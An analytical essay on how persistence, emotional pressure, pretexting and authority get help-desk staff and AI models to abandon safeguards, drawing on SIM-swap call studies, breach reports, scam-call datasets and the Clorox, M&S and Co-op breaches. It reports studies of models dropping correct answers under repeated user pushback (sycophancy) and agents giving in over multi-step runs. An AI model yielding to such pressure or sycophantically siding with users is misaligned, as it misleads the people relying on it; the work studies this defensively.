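# Persistence and emotional pressure as ways of getting people and AI models to drop a safeguard

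## What it means to be talked out of a rule, and how to tell what did it

A safeguard is a rule, check or refusal that a person or AI model must keep even when asked to drop it. A help-desk agent verifies callers before resetting a password. Employees approve only the logins they started. A suspect who has asked for a lawyer stays silent until the lawyer comes, and an AI model refuses the requests its developers trained it to refuse. Each of these safeguards is sometimes dropped during an ordinary conversation. When the aim is access, money or information, security professionals use the term social engineering for influencing a person instead of breaking software.

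People may drop a safeguard because somebody keeps asking and pleading until they give in. But they may also have believed a false identity, deferred to rank or accepted an argument, and sometimes nobody applied the safeguard in the first place. The right defence depends on the cause. A company that loses passwords to impostors needs a better way of verifying callers, and limiting repeat calls would do little to help. That limit may be the right defence if callers are wearing its staff down.

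Phone companies, for example, use SIM cards to tie a phone number to a device. Whoever gets a number moved to a new card receives the owner's calls and the login codes that websites send by text message, so customer service clerks should check who is calling before they move one. In 2019, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues placed 50 calls to five American prepaid carriers to request such moves, using accounts they had set up themselves, for *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*. The callers knew only the customer's name and phone number. When they could not answer a check, they claimed to have forgotten or gave a wrong answer, and continued with the call. Clerks at two of the carriers moved the number in nine of the calls, although the caller had not passed a single check.

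Lee and colleagues write that their callers used no social engineering beyond scripted answers and persistence through failed checks. This slightly understates what the callers did, since each of them also posed as the customer and gave an invented reason for needing the change. Some clerks also forgot to run a check, and the carriers' computer systems let the change through anyway. The nine successes therefore involve a false identity, some persistence and, at least in part, a safeguard that never operated, and the count alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

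### Five routes past a safeguard

Plain asking, the simplest route, is a single request with no false claim, no pressure and no reason beyond the wish itself. It belongs on the list because people often say yes to it, and because another route can be credited with an effect only if it succeeds more often than plain asking does.

Plain repetition means making the same request or claim again with no new reason and no emotional framing. This is narrower than "persistence" in ordinary speech, which also covers a caller who changes the request by asking for something smaller, or who argues by giving a better reason.

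Emotional pressure covers pleading, guilt, distress, anger and appeals to sympathy. The caller may be sincere. Unlike the other routes, it works on how the clerk feels about refusing, and verifying the caller's identity does not remove it.

Pretexting is social engineering that uses an invented identity or situation, usually in live conversation. The use of authority is closely related because an outside caller usually has to use a false identity to claim rank. However, a real manager can also pressure a clerk to skip a check without inventing anything.

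Argument, finally, means giving reasons why the rule does not apply or should yield this once. It can overlap with pretexting. Suppose a caller says that the system for sending codes is down, so the clerk cannot reasonably insist on one. If the system is actually working, the argument rests on a pretext. A workable test is whether the clerk would still have agreed knowing all the facts. If so, the reasoning persuaded the clerk, and if not, the false claim did.

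Real episodes mix these. A caller claims to be an employee who has lost her phone, hears no, rings again, and says that she will lose her job. When she finally points out that the clerk's own manual allows exceptions, the clerk gives in. The argument about the manual may have persuaded the clerk, but any fourth attempt might have worked, and the clerk might not have kept listening if she hadn't claimed to be a colleague. Anything a caller tries after the first refusal also repeats the request, so persistence will be present in nearly every long episode, whether or not it contributed to the outcome.

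### Cialdini's principles and what they leave out

Much of the research on social engineering sorts attacks by a different scheme, the six principles of gaining compliance that the psychologist Robert Cialdini named in his 1984 book *Influence*. *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks*, by Jones, Armstrong and colleagues, briefly defines each one ("vishing" is phishing, or fraud by deceptive message, done by phone). Authority is the tendency not to question those in charge. Social proof is the tendency to do what others are doing, especially when they share the risk. Liking includes trust in people one knows, finds attractive or resembles. Commitment is the wish to act in line with earlier promises. Scarcity is the pull of whatever is running out, including time. Reciprocation is the felt duty to return a favour. Cialdini has since added a seventh principle,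 unity.

Persistence is not on Cialdini's list, or on two others, by Gragg and by Stajano and Wilson, that researchers later merged with it to describe scams. Those two do include strong emotion, kindness and time pressure. Jones and colleagues coded 86 real scam calls with 34 yes-or-no questions drawn largely from such lists. None of the questions was about a caller repeating a request after a refusal, so the results can't show how often that happened.

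The category labels in this coding scheme also need careful reading. A caller's claim to belong to a reputable institution counts as "authority", although it is often just pretexting. Stirring up stress or anger counts as "distraction". The satisfaction of helping the caller, which is close to what a pleading caller offers, counts as "social proof". Because emotional pressure is spread across the main categories, anyone studying it has to look at the individual questions.

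### Three meanings of "main way"

The claim that persistence is the main way people get past safeguards can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

The claim that persistence works best can mean that it accounts for the largest share of successful cases. *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* provides this kind of evidence. It takes 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers, breaks successful attacks into single exchanges between attacker and target, and finds authority in use considerably more often than any other of Cialdini's principles. Without data on failed attempts, though, a large share may only reflect what attackers like to try. Suppose attackers use one route 90 times and succeed in a tenth of the attempts, and use another 10 times and succeed in half. The first route produces nine successes and the second five, so the first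 has the larger share even though each attempt is much less likely to succeed.

The second meaning is the largest effect per attempt, and measuring it requires knowing how often each route fails. Lawall (2025), in *Quantifying Persuasion*, compared the two rankings in 300 phishing samples and found that they differed. Scarcity was the most frequent principle but did not significantly predict whether the target fell for the message, while liking and authority did. However, attackers who invoke authority may also write better messages or pick easier targets, and a statistical model can adjust only for measured differences.

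The third meaning is the effect that a route adds while everything else stays the same. The cleanest way to find it is an experiment that makes the same request with and without the element being tested. Bullee, Montoya and colleagues (2015), in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees with a scripted request for their office keys. Half of the visitors invoked authority, and the researchers had warned a random half of the employees about social engineering beforehand. Of the unwarned employees, 62.5% handed over their keys, against 37.0% of the warned ones. Invoking authority made no significant difference. Similarly, van der Kleij, van ‘t Hoff—De Goede and colleagues (2023), in *Social engineering and the disclosure of personal identifiable information*, found that 2,426 people disclosed more personal data when the request drew on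 reciprocation, but not when it drew on authority.

Authority can therefore appear in most accounts of successful attempts and still add little to a request's chance of success. I would not conclude more than that from two experiments. A sample of 118 employees is too small to rule out a modest effect, and a stranger at the office door may carry less authority than a convincing call from the head of finance.

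The separate effects of two tactics need not add up to their combined effect. In a hypothetical case, a plain request succeeds 2% of the time, a false identity raises this to 10%, repetition alone raises it to 4%, and the two together raise it to 40%. Repetition then adds 2 percentage points for an honest caller and 30 for an impostor. There is no single answer to which tactic was responsible for the impostor's success, since most of it depends on both.

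### The arithmetic of asking again

Repetition is harder to measure than the other routes, because only guards who refused the first request ever receive a second. The useful quantity is the chance of yielding at the next request: among those who have refused so far, the share who give in when asked once more. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, take it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long something lasts before it fails, and apply it to sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of what is correct. They write h(t) for the chance that a model abandons its correct answer at round t, given that it has held out until then. The chance S(n) that it is still holding out after n rounds is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

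S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

The same bookkeeping works for a clerk. In the simplest case the chance is the same number p at every request, and the probability of at least one success within n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, a hundred requests succeed with a probability of about 63%, and it takes 69 to pass the halfway mark. (All the numbers in this and the following examples are illustrative.)

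In this example, the hundredth request has the same 1% chance of success as the first, so the earlier requests haven't changed the guard. The requester succeeds by trying many times. Repetition looks very effective when measured by the share of successes that come after at least one refusal, which is more than 98%, but weak when measured by the chance of success per attempt.

Attrition, or wearing down, is the stronger claim that each further request is more likely to succeed than the one before. If the chance of success rises by one percentage point per request, from 1% at the first to 10% at the tenth, the probability of at least one success in ten requests is about 43%, compared with under 10% if the chance stays at 1%.

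Suppose instead that a fifth of all guards agree to the first request and the rest never agree. The success rate is 20% after one request and still 20% after a hundred, so repetition adds nothing, no matter how many people report that they kept asking.

| Pattern | Chance of yielding at the next request | Ten requests to one guard | One request to each of ten guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance | Stays at 1% | about 10% | about 10% |
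| Attrition | Rises from 1% to 10% | about 43% | about 10% |
| Mixed population | 20% at first, then zero | 20% | about 89% |

A flat line suggests that every request has the same chance of success, a rising line suggests attrition, and a line that starts high and drops suggests a mix of soft and firm guards. Real data are harder to interpret because these patterns can overlap. If half the guards in a group have a 30% chance of yielding at every request and half have a 1% chance, the chance that a remaining guard yields falls from 15.5% at the first request to about 2% at the tenth, even though no guard changes. It falls because the soft guards tend to yield early, leaving mostly firm ones. This sorting can also hide attrition if the firm guards are slowly weakening while the soft ones drop out. A falling line is therefore weak evidence against attrition. Since sorting pushes the line down,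 a rise is better evidence that guards are being worn down.

This is not proof, however, because a caller's chance of success can rise with repeated attempts even if the clerk's resolve doesn't change. In one of the calls by Lee and colleagues, a clerk told the caller the month of a date on the account, let the caller guess the day several times, and said whether the guesses were getting closer. Even without those hints, a guess among 31 days has about a 3% chance of being right on the first try and nearly 5% after ten misses, because fewer days remain.

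An agent's chance of giving in can also rise simply as time passes. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave AI agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or a larger reward for waiting. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run or hold out for one twice as large, and nobody tried to persuade it either way. Over 84,540 runs, the agents gave in roughly one time in six. The chance of giving in at the next step stayed nearly flat for some models, spiked early for others, and for others was high early and rose again late. Tiredness or boredom made up 19.7% of the agents' stated reasons in late failures, compared with 10.6% overall, though Bogdanov and colleagues treat these statements as text to analyse and not as direct evidence of the cause. If some agents weaken with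 no persuader present, a test of attrition needs a comparison group that goes through the same number of steps without pressure.

The last column of the table covers trying another clerk, which is easily mistaken for persistence. A caller who hangs up and rings again will often reach a different clerk, who is hearing the request for the first time. In the mixed population, this is far more effective than arguing with the clerk who refused, since one soft clerk among ten is enough. Under attrition it is a mistake, because each new clerk starts fresh. In *An Analysis of Social Engineering Principles in Effective Phishing*, Ferreira and Lenzini describe the same imbalance in email, where a company has to worry about every message to every employee, while an attacker needs an answer from only one key person, for instance in finance.

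Large organisations are exposed to this even when each employee is quite reliable. If each login approval request has a constant 1% chance of being approved, sending a hundred requests to one employee (login-prompt flooding) succeeds about 63% of the time, and so does sending one request to each of a hundred employees. Only the first could involve wearing anyone down, but a record that gives only the number of requests and the eventual success fits both. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know who received each request, and in what order.

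## What breach records and recorded scam calls show

Claims about how often attackers get in by persuading someone are usually based on breach reports. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, nearly all from the year to October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the cases, including forensics firms, police forces and cyber insurers. Social engineering was the third most common pattern, at 16% of breaches. Exploited software flaws were the most common way in, at 31%, compared with 16% for phishing and 6% for pretexting.

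The pretexting figure matters most for persistence, because in pretexting the attacker is at the other end of a call, chat or email thread and can respond to a refusal. A phishing message, as Verizon uses the term, is one that the victim reads and acts on alone. The 6% is therefore a rough guide to the share of breaches that began with an exchange in which an attacker could have worn the victim down. The true share could be higher, because Verizon counts the earliest action that investigators could establish, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may have got it from a phone call months before.

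Two larger figures from the same report are easy to misread. Some kind of social action appeared in 21% of breaches, including ones that Verizon files under other patterns. A "human element" appeared in 62%, but that figure includes any unintended human contribution, such as an employee emailing a spreadsheet to the wrong customer.

The shares also depend on the list of categories. This year Verizon added pretexting to its list of ways attackers get in. The share for abused credentials was 13%, but it would have been 16% without the addition.

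Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put social engineering at 36% of its cases from May 2024 to May 2025, more than twice Verizon's 16%. Both figures can be right. An incident-response firm sees the organisations that hire it, often after an intrusion too serious or puzzling to handle alone, and its investigators may be able to trace a case back to the phone call that started it. Verizon's pooled data include many less detailed records. Verizon also collected cases in bulk this year from large extortion and espionage campaigns and from ransomware groups' activity. If attackers exploit one software flaw at hundreds of organisations, such a collection can gain hundreds of breaches that involved no social engineering.

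Neither percentage measures a given company's chance of suffering such a breach. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue explains that an attack enters the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and the case meets the quality criteria and is available to a contributor.

One set of Verizon's figures, from simulated attacks on companies' own staff, does include failures. The median success rate was 1.4% across 8,395 email campaigns and close to 2% across 35 campaigns by phone call or text message. Verizon acknowledges that 35 is a small sample. The 2% figure also combines calls with texts, so it doesn't show how often a live caller succeeds, or how often one succeeds by continuing to ask after a refusal. Even so, if an attacker had an independent 2% chance of success with each employee, trying 100 employees once each would give about an 87% chance of at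 least one success.

### What investigators record about an attack

Verizon converts its contributors' cases into a common coding scheme, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), which has fields for who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how it was affected. Social actions exploit people by "deception, manipulation, intimidation, etc." For each one, coders choose a variety, such as phishing, pretexting or baiting, and a channel, such as email or phone.

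Coded breach records don't show what share of breaches involved pleading. If a caller posing as an employee gets a help-desk agent to reset a password, the coder enters an outside attacker, pretexting and a phone call, whether the agent agreed at once or refused four times before giving in to a caller in tears. The only form of repeated asking counted separately is flooding someone with login prompts, for which Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report gives a figure.

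Coders can also draw the line between phishing and pretexting in different places. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which publishes mappings between security frameworks, lists the VERIS definition of pretexting. It is dialogue that uses an invented scenario and does not transfer data. In the Center's listing, phishing covers every attack with a name ending in "-ishing" and always gets data from the victim. By those definitions, a scam call that extracts a password is phishing, even if the caller tells an elaborate story. But Verizon's 2026 report counts voice phishing as pretexting, so the 6% depends partly on which rule the coder follows.

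Verizon's written accounts of attacks reveal more about tactics than the codes do. In one common kind of breach, attackers sign an employee up for so much spam that the inbox becomes unusable. Someone claiming to be from the IT help desk then offers to fix it if the employee shares access to the computer. Nobody asks for anything during the barrage, which is meant to make the false identity believable. The employee gives access to get help rather than to end repeated requests.

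About a quarter of the espionage-motivated incidents in Verizon's data involved social engineering. The attacker typically built rapport with the target over a long period, for example by posing as a recruiter. This is a different kind of persistence, because the effort goes into earning trust before the harmful request, and the target may never have refused anything.

### What scammers say to their targets

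Studies that code the conversation itself provide more direct evidence. *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (2018) analyses 74 scenarios from books. Authority was by far the most common principle, and single exchanges more often relied on one principle than on several. Jones and colleagues coded 86 scam calls from articles and videos and found that authority, social proof and distraction were the most widely used categories. Because the scheme they used spreads emotional pressure across its main categories, those totals may include some pleading.

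Newer coding schemes have more categories but still none for persistence. *PsyScam* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) labelled 1,126 scam reports with nine techniques: authority, promises of riches, fear, liking, urgency, pretext, reciprocity, consistency and social proof. A language model proposed the labels and picked out the passage supporting each one, and human annotators then checked them. The model tended to propose too many techniques and rarely missed a relevant one, but its search was limited to the nine on the list. If a victim had written "he rang every day until I paid", the scheme would have had no label for that persistence.

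The category closest to plain repetition is consistency, which Ma, Ma and colleagues illustrate with a scammer who has the victim fill in a form and later asks for an investment. That scammer also comes back repeatedly, but asks for more each time and relies on the victim having already said yes, whereas plain repetition follows a refusal.

Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) used a similar list of nine in a much larger study, *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*. They analysed 102,054 reports that people had sent to Scam Tracker, a public website of the Better Business Bureau in the United States. Techniques for gaining credibility, mainly impersonation, appeared in nearly every type of scam. Authority and fear were each used in more than 70% of the reported scams in the name of the government or the law.

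In the reports, 75.55% contained at least two techniques. This can be consistent with the book scenarios, despite seeming to contradict them, because the book study counted principles within a single exchange, while a Scam Tracker report describes a whole scam, which may last weeks. A scammer who uses one technique at a time will still have used several by the end.

Ma, Yanai and colleagues found that each additional technique was associated with a 26.27% higher expected loss, after adjusting for the type of scam and the length of the report. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 45%, so the size of the association is uncertain. Its cause is also uncertain, because a scam that goes on for months gives the scammer time to try more techniques and take more money, and the length of a written report is a poor measure of how long the scam lasted.

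The same study has the best evidence here that emotional appeals work. Its "relationship scams" category includes fake romances, fake charities and callers who pretend to be a relative in an emergency. Nearly half of the reports in this category mentioned a financial loss, the highest share of the six categories. Unlike breach records, Scam Tracker also includes reports from people who lost nothing, so this share is at least a rough success rate.

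However, this rate covers only people who chose to file a report. Someone who lost savings to a fake partner has a strong reason to file one, while someone who ignored a stranger's flirtatious message probably doesn't bother. The group also includes both sudden pleas for help from a supposed relative and courtships that take months, and the published figures don't separate the two at this level. The emergency plea also depends on the false identity, since few people would send bail money to a crying caller they knew was a stranger.

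In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) classified by tactic the scammers' 35,340 turns in 5,645 Chinese-language phone conversations. Gathering information made up 31.5% of the turns, psychological pressure 27.0% and building trust 23.7%. Demands for money made up about 1.4%, as did evasion, such as disappearing after the fraud. The remaining 15.0% had no tactical purpose.

A share of 27.0% sounds like support for the view that scammers wear people down. The finer labels point elsewhere:

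| Kind of psychological pressure | Turns | Share of pressure turns |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a benefit | 4,512 | 47.2% |
| Creating urgency | 3,332 | 34.9% |
| Fear or threats | 1,202 | 12.6% |
| Controlling information | 462 | 4.8% |
| Inducing guilt | 16 | 0.2% |

Nearly half of the "pressure" consisted of offers, such as a coupon for installing an app. Guilt appeared in 16 of 35,340 turns, or about one in 2,200. Thirty pressure turns had no more specific label.

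A language model wrote these calls for an earlier dataset, because legal and privacy restrictions prevent researchers from getting most recordings of real scam calls. The counts therefore show which techniques a language model uses when asked to write a scam call. Real scammers may plead far more. The calls are also short, averaging 6.3 scammer turns, which leaves little time to wear someone down. Each turn could be assigned only one technique, so a turn that combined urgency with guilt would count as one or the other.

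Two AI models assigned the labels and agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement). Two people who relabelled a sample agreed less, with a kappa of 0.69 between them and 0.51 to 0.66 with the models. Much of the disagreement was about whether something counted as building trust or applying pressure. The 27.0% figure would probably change somewhat with different annotators, but hardly enough to make guilt common.

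The benchmark gives little evidence of how often the scammers succeeded. Lee, Sul and colleagues report that 85.8% of the calls reached the information-gathering stage, but a call counts as reaching that stage once the scammer asks for information, whether or not the victim provides it.

### Frequent tactics and effective ones

One recent result appears to conflict with the prominence of authority in books and scam calls. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, Omer and Pöhn (2026) showed 12 people in Munich 25 simulated attacks that combined five psychological appeals with five channels. After each one, they asked, "Would you respond to the message/call?" Authority got the fewest yes answers (13.3%), followed by curiosity (23.3%), fear (26.6%), trust (33.3%) and greed (40%). Voice calls got a yes 6.6% of the time, compared with 48.3% for ordinary phishing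 emails.

These results measure stated intentions rather than behaviour. The participants looked at screenshots or listened to short recordings, with nothing to click and nothing at stake. They were asked to imagine that they were called Max Mustermann, the German equivalent of John Doe, but were otherwise themselves. In the authority scenario, a company's chief financial officer wanted them to open a financial report and confirm its status the same day. The median age was 22.5, and many participants presumably had no chief financial officer above them. Omer and Pöhn partly attribute the authority result to the scenario, which struck participants as fake or as unsuited to a phone call or text. They also note that an earlier study of phishing emails found authority the most persuasive strategy.

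The voice result has a similar weakness. Unlike an email, a live caller can answer doubts and try again after a refusal, but a recording in a synthetic voice can do neither. In Verizon's workplace simulations, the order was reversed, with calls and texts working slightly better than email. The results for email differ even more. In Omer and Pöhn's study, 48.3% of answers favoured responding to a phishing email, whereas Verizon's median email campaign fooled 1.4% of its targets. Part of that gap may come from employees who never opened the message, since Omer and Pöhn's participants had to look at every one.

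The weak result for authority agrees with the experiment in which visitors asked employees for their office keys, where invoking authority did not help significantly. But the Munich study had 12 people and one scenario per appeal, so it adds little weight to that finding. Its result on fear is more useful. The fear scenario was a warning that PayPal had frozen the participant's account. Fear was the most common reason for responding to it, but worry about security was also the most common reason for not responding, and one participant planned to check the PayPal app instead. Emotional pressure can apparently prompt people to verify a claim.

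Combining these sources into a measure of effectiveness would require two shares for each tactic, its share among successful attempts and its share among all attempts:

success rate with the tactic ÷ overall success rate = share among successes ÷ share among all attempts

If authority appears in 60% of successes but in 80% of all attempts, attempts that use it succeed less often than average. The book scenarios show only how often a tactic appears among successes. The synthetic calls give roughly its share among attempts, but the scammers are imaginary and there are no outcomes. Dividing one share by the other would be meaningless because they describe different populations.

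By the same arithmetic, pleading could be rare and still work unusually well. If it appeared in only 0.5% of attempts but in 2% of successes (invented numbers), attempts with pleading would succeed four times as often as the average attempt. The books also probably undercount it, because social engineers who write about their work choose episodes worth telling, and a clever impersonation makes a better story than a caller who rang nine times until somebody got tired.

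Counts of pleading are also likely to be low because a caller whose false identity convinces the first agent has no need to plead. Pleading will therefore tend to come after a refusal, and it could rescue a good share of the calls that were about to fail while still being rare across all calls. Measuring its effect would require comparing refused callers who plead with refused callers who simply ask again, using complete transcripts of both failed and successful calls with every refusal marked. Parts of some real help-desk calls became public in the lawsuit over the 2023 breach at Clorox, the American bleach maker, but those calls succeeded.

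## A help desk that gave out passwords: Clorox and Cognizant

From 2013, Clorox paid Cognizant, a large IT services company, to run the help desk that Clorox employees called when they couldn't log in. On 11 August 2023 an intruder called the desk posing as an employee and, according to Clorox, got working login details. Clorox sued Cognizant in a California state court in July 2025. Nearly everything public about the calls comes from Clorox's complaint, which gives only Clorox's side and quotes the parts of the recordings that Clorox chose.

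### The rule and the calls

According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), agents had to verify a caller's identity before resetting a login. They had to direct the caller to MyID, a tool that let employees verify themselves and reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the caller's MyID username and manager's name. After a reset, the agent had to email both the employee and the manager, which would alert the employee if someone else had requested the reset.

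Clorox added the MyID step in January 2023. It alleges that Cognizant's internal notes marked agents as "educated" on the new process that February, according to CPO Magazine's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for Alleged IT Help Desk Failures*.

The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* has the most detailed sequence of the calls. The intruder called three times that day about one employee's account. In the first call, the caller asked for a new password for Okta, a service that manages employee logins. The agent told the caller to connect to Clorox's private network and, when the caller had no password for that either, reset both. The caller then reported trouble with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and the agent reset that too. Later the help desk reset the second factor and the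 Okta login again, and changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes.

The intruder used this access to find another employee, who worked in IT security, and got that person's multi-factor authentication reset in two more calls. In all, the desk allegedly made eight changes in five calls and refused no requests. CPO Magazine counts three calls over two days, perhaps because the complaint includes three partial transcripts.

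The published lines contain no pleading, anger or threats. When the caller said, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," the agent immediately offered to provide one. An agent also offered to stay on the line while the caller tried a temporary password. The closest thing to an obstacle was the instruction to connect to the private network, which was a technical step, not an identity check.

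The transcripts are weaker evidence about the rest of the calls, because they are partial and much of the complaint is redacted. Clorox also has a reason to quote the passages where the caller made the least effort, since Cognizant looks more negligent if it was easy to fool. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist not involved in the case, said that a fair evaluation would need the full transcripts, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*.

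### The losses and the lawsuit

Clorox is claiming $380 million, plus punitive damages. About $49 million of that is for repairing the damage, and most of the rest is for lost business. Clorox reported the $49 million figure to the US financial regulator in January 2024, before the dispute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack*. Clorox had recovered $100 million from insurers by the time it sued.

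The $380 million reflects the five bad phone calls, but also what the stolen logins opened and how quickly Clorox recovered, and each side blames the other for those last two factors. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours but had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It also alleges that Cognizant was slow to shut down the affected accounts, and that another contractor later restored some databases Cognizant had declared impossible to restore.

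Cognizant replied that Clorox had an "inept internal cybersecurity system". In its fullest statement, which appears in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, Cognizant said that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In that statement, it did not mention the recordings or claim that any agent checked the caller's identity.

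In March 2026, a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. The complaint also alleged gross negligence, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The 2013 contract capped damages except for gross negligence. According to *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note on the case by the law firm Hunton, the court declined to strike the $380 million claim and treated login resets as a critical security function rather than a low-level administrative task.

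At this stage, a judge considers only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so that ruling contains no finding about what happened on the phone. Clorox has asked for a jury trial, where the recordings could be tested as evidence.

### What got the caller through

Reynolds also told Reuters that if the hackers only had to call and ask straight out, "that's not social engineering". This definition is too narrow. Help-desk agents routinely reset passwords for employees, but presumably would not knowingly do so for an outsider. The request therefore depended on a false identity, which makes it pretexting, a form of social engineering. The hackers needed very little to support that identity because, according to Clorox, nobody checked it.

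Clorox describes no refusals by the help desk. The intruder called back each time after a success, to renew access or to get into another account, so the calls weren't persistence in the sense of repeating a refused request. We therefore can't use this case to estimate how likely an agent who refused would be to give in at the next request.

The extra calls increased the harm because the IT security employee's account had privileged access to the network. They also gave agents more chances to become suspicious, since one who saw the same login reset twice in a day might have wondered why. But the published reports don't establish whether one agent took all the calls, and a different agent may have had no reason to look at the earlier ones.

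If Clorox's account is right, the unused check mattered more than anything the caller said. But asking the questions might not have kept this intruder out. A manager's name isn't much of a secret, and Scattered Spider, the loose criminal group that several outlets link to the attack, is known for researching a company's procedures and structure. The emails may have been the stronger protection, since the manager could still read one even if the intruder knew the manager's name. However, the same agent was responsible for both the questions and the emails, so both could fail because of one person.

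### Why refusing is costly for the agent

An agent who refuses a genuine employee still has to deal with a caller who is locked out and possibly angry. If the employer rates agents on caller satisfaction and call length, refusing hurts both scores, while quickly giving an impostor a password improves them.

Suppose that one caller in 10,000 is an impostor, and that one genuine caller in ten resents being checked, at a cost to the agent of one unit of trouble each time. Skipping the check saves the agent about 1,000 units for every impostor let in. From a purely selfish point of view, checking pays only if a single mistake would cost the agent more than that. For the company the balance is very different, because the same mistake can stop production. (The numbers are illustrative, and most agents presumably care about more than their scores.)

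Outsourcing can widen this gap. The agent works for the contractor, but most of the damage falls on the client, and a cap on damages limits how much the client can recover from the contractor. An outside agent is also less likely to recognise an employee's voice or know that the employee is on holiday. But the contractor has its own reasons to enforce the rule, since it can lose a large client and end up in court.

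BeyondMachines' *Clorox sues Cognizant over 2023 cyberattack* also says that help desks in general are under pressure to please callers and close requests fast, but it offers no data. The published accounts of the lawsuit don't include the targets Cognizant set for its agents. Pressure of this kind is a plausible explanation for the Clorox calls, but nobody has shown that it was the cause.

### Marks and Spencer and Co-op

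In April 2025, impostors got into the systems of two British retailers, apparently with more preparation. Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks and Spencer (M&S), described the first attack to MPs that July, in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The intruders entered on 17 April through what Norman called "sophisticated impersonation". He said they appeared as a particular individual, with that person's details, rather than just turning up and asking for a new password. M&S discovered them two days later and estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries.

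Norman added that the entry involved a third party but did not name it. Suspicion fell on Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the IT company that ran M&S's help desk, and the committee's chair later wrote to TCS to ask about its work for M&S and Co-op, according to Computer Weekly. TCS's involvement remains unconfirmed. M&S has since given the help-desk contract to another supplier, but a TCS spokesperson said in Retail Systems' *M&S ends TCS helpdesk contract* that the tender began in January 2025 and that M&S made its choice well before the attack.

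At Co-op, the attackers did have to pass an identity check. Rob Elsey, its chief digital information officer, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that they impersonated an employee and answered several security questions correctly, which got the account reset. They began to misuse the account about an hour later, and Co-op's monitoring systems detected this within minutes. The attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, but Co-op stopped them from deploying ransomware, software that locks a company's files until the company pays.

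Both retailers called the attacks sophisticated, which makes their own security look better. Clorox, which is suing its contractor, has a similar interest in insisting that its attacker used no elaborate ploy. Elsey's statement about the security questions is more informative than either description, because it is specific and reflects poorly on Co-op's own procedure.

Neither Norman nor Elsey mentioned pleading or repeated requests, though each said very little about the conversation. Norman also said that 50,000 people worked on M&S's systems and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. An attacker with that many targets has little reason to spend time wearing one person down.

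### What happened when researchers made the calls

These breaches are known because the impostors succeeded. Lee and colleagues at Princeton also recorded failures when they called phone carriers and asked them to move a number to a new SIM card. Between May and July 2019, they tried ten accounts at each of five carriers. All ten attempts succeeded at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, PhoneArena reported. TracFone moved the number six times and US Mobile three times, for a total of 39 successes in 50 attempts. The nine successes at TracFone and US Mobile were the calls in which the caller passed no check at all.

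Lee and colleagues found that an attacker generally had to pass only the most vulnerable check, because a caller who failed one check usually got another.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a carrier has three checks, which an impostor passes with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 60%, each independent of the others. If passing any one is enough, the impostor's chance of success is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 66%

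If the carrier requires all three checks, an impostor's chance of getting through falls to 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.60, or 0.3%. But if a genuine customer has a 90% chance of passing each check, requiring all three admits only about 73% of genuine customers, while accepting any one admits 99.9%. A carrier that hears mostly from genuine customers will be tempted to accept any one, for much the same reason that an agent is tempted to skip a check.

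Persistence can therefore also work without wearing anyone down, because a caller who fails a difficult check and keeps trying may reach an easier one.

The study doesn't show how much persistence helped, because all the callers were prepared to continue after a failed check and there was no comparison group that gave up at the first failure. The researchers made only one call per account, so they didn't test calling back after a refusal. They also tried a handful of postpaid accounts and found very tentative evidence that some carriers checked those callers more strictly.

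The results describe American carriers in 2019, and some of their practices have since changed. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call logs to verify customers, according to Fierce Wireless' *Researchers identify 5 prepaid carriers as vulnerable to SIM swap fraud*. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, adopted rules that require mobile carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number, notify them of such requests and have a procedure for failed attempts. Carriers must also keep clerks from seeing a caller's account information until the caller has passed authentication, which should prevent hints like those one clerk gave the researchers. The commission postponed the July 2024 compliance date while the government reviewed the paperwork involved.

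### Calling back and removing discretion

In a call-back, the agent hangs up and calls the number the company already has for the employee. This rings the real employee's phone, even if an impostor knows every security answer and sounds desperate. A call-back would probably have worked at Co-op, where the security questions failed.

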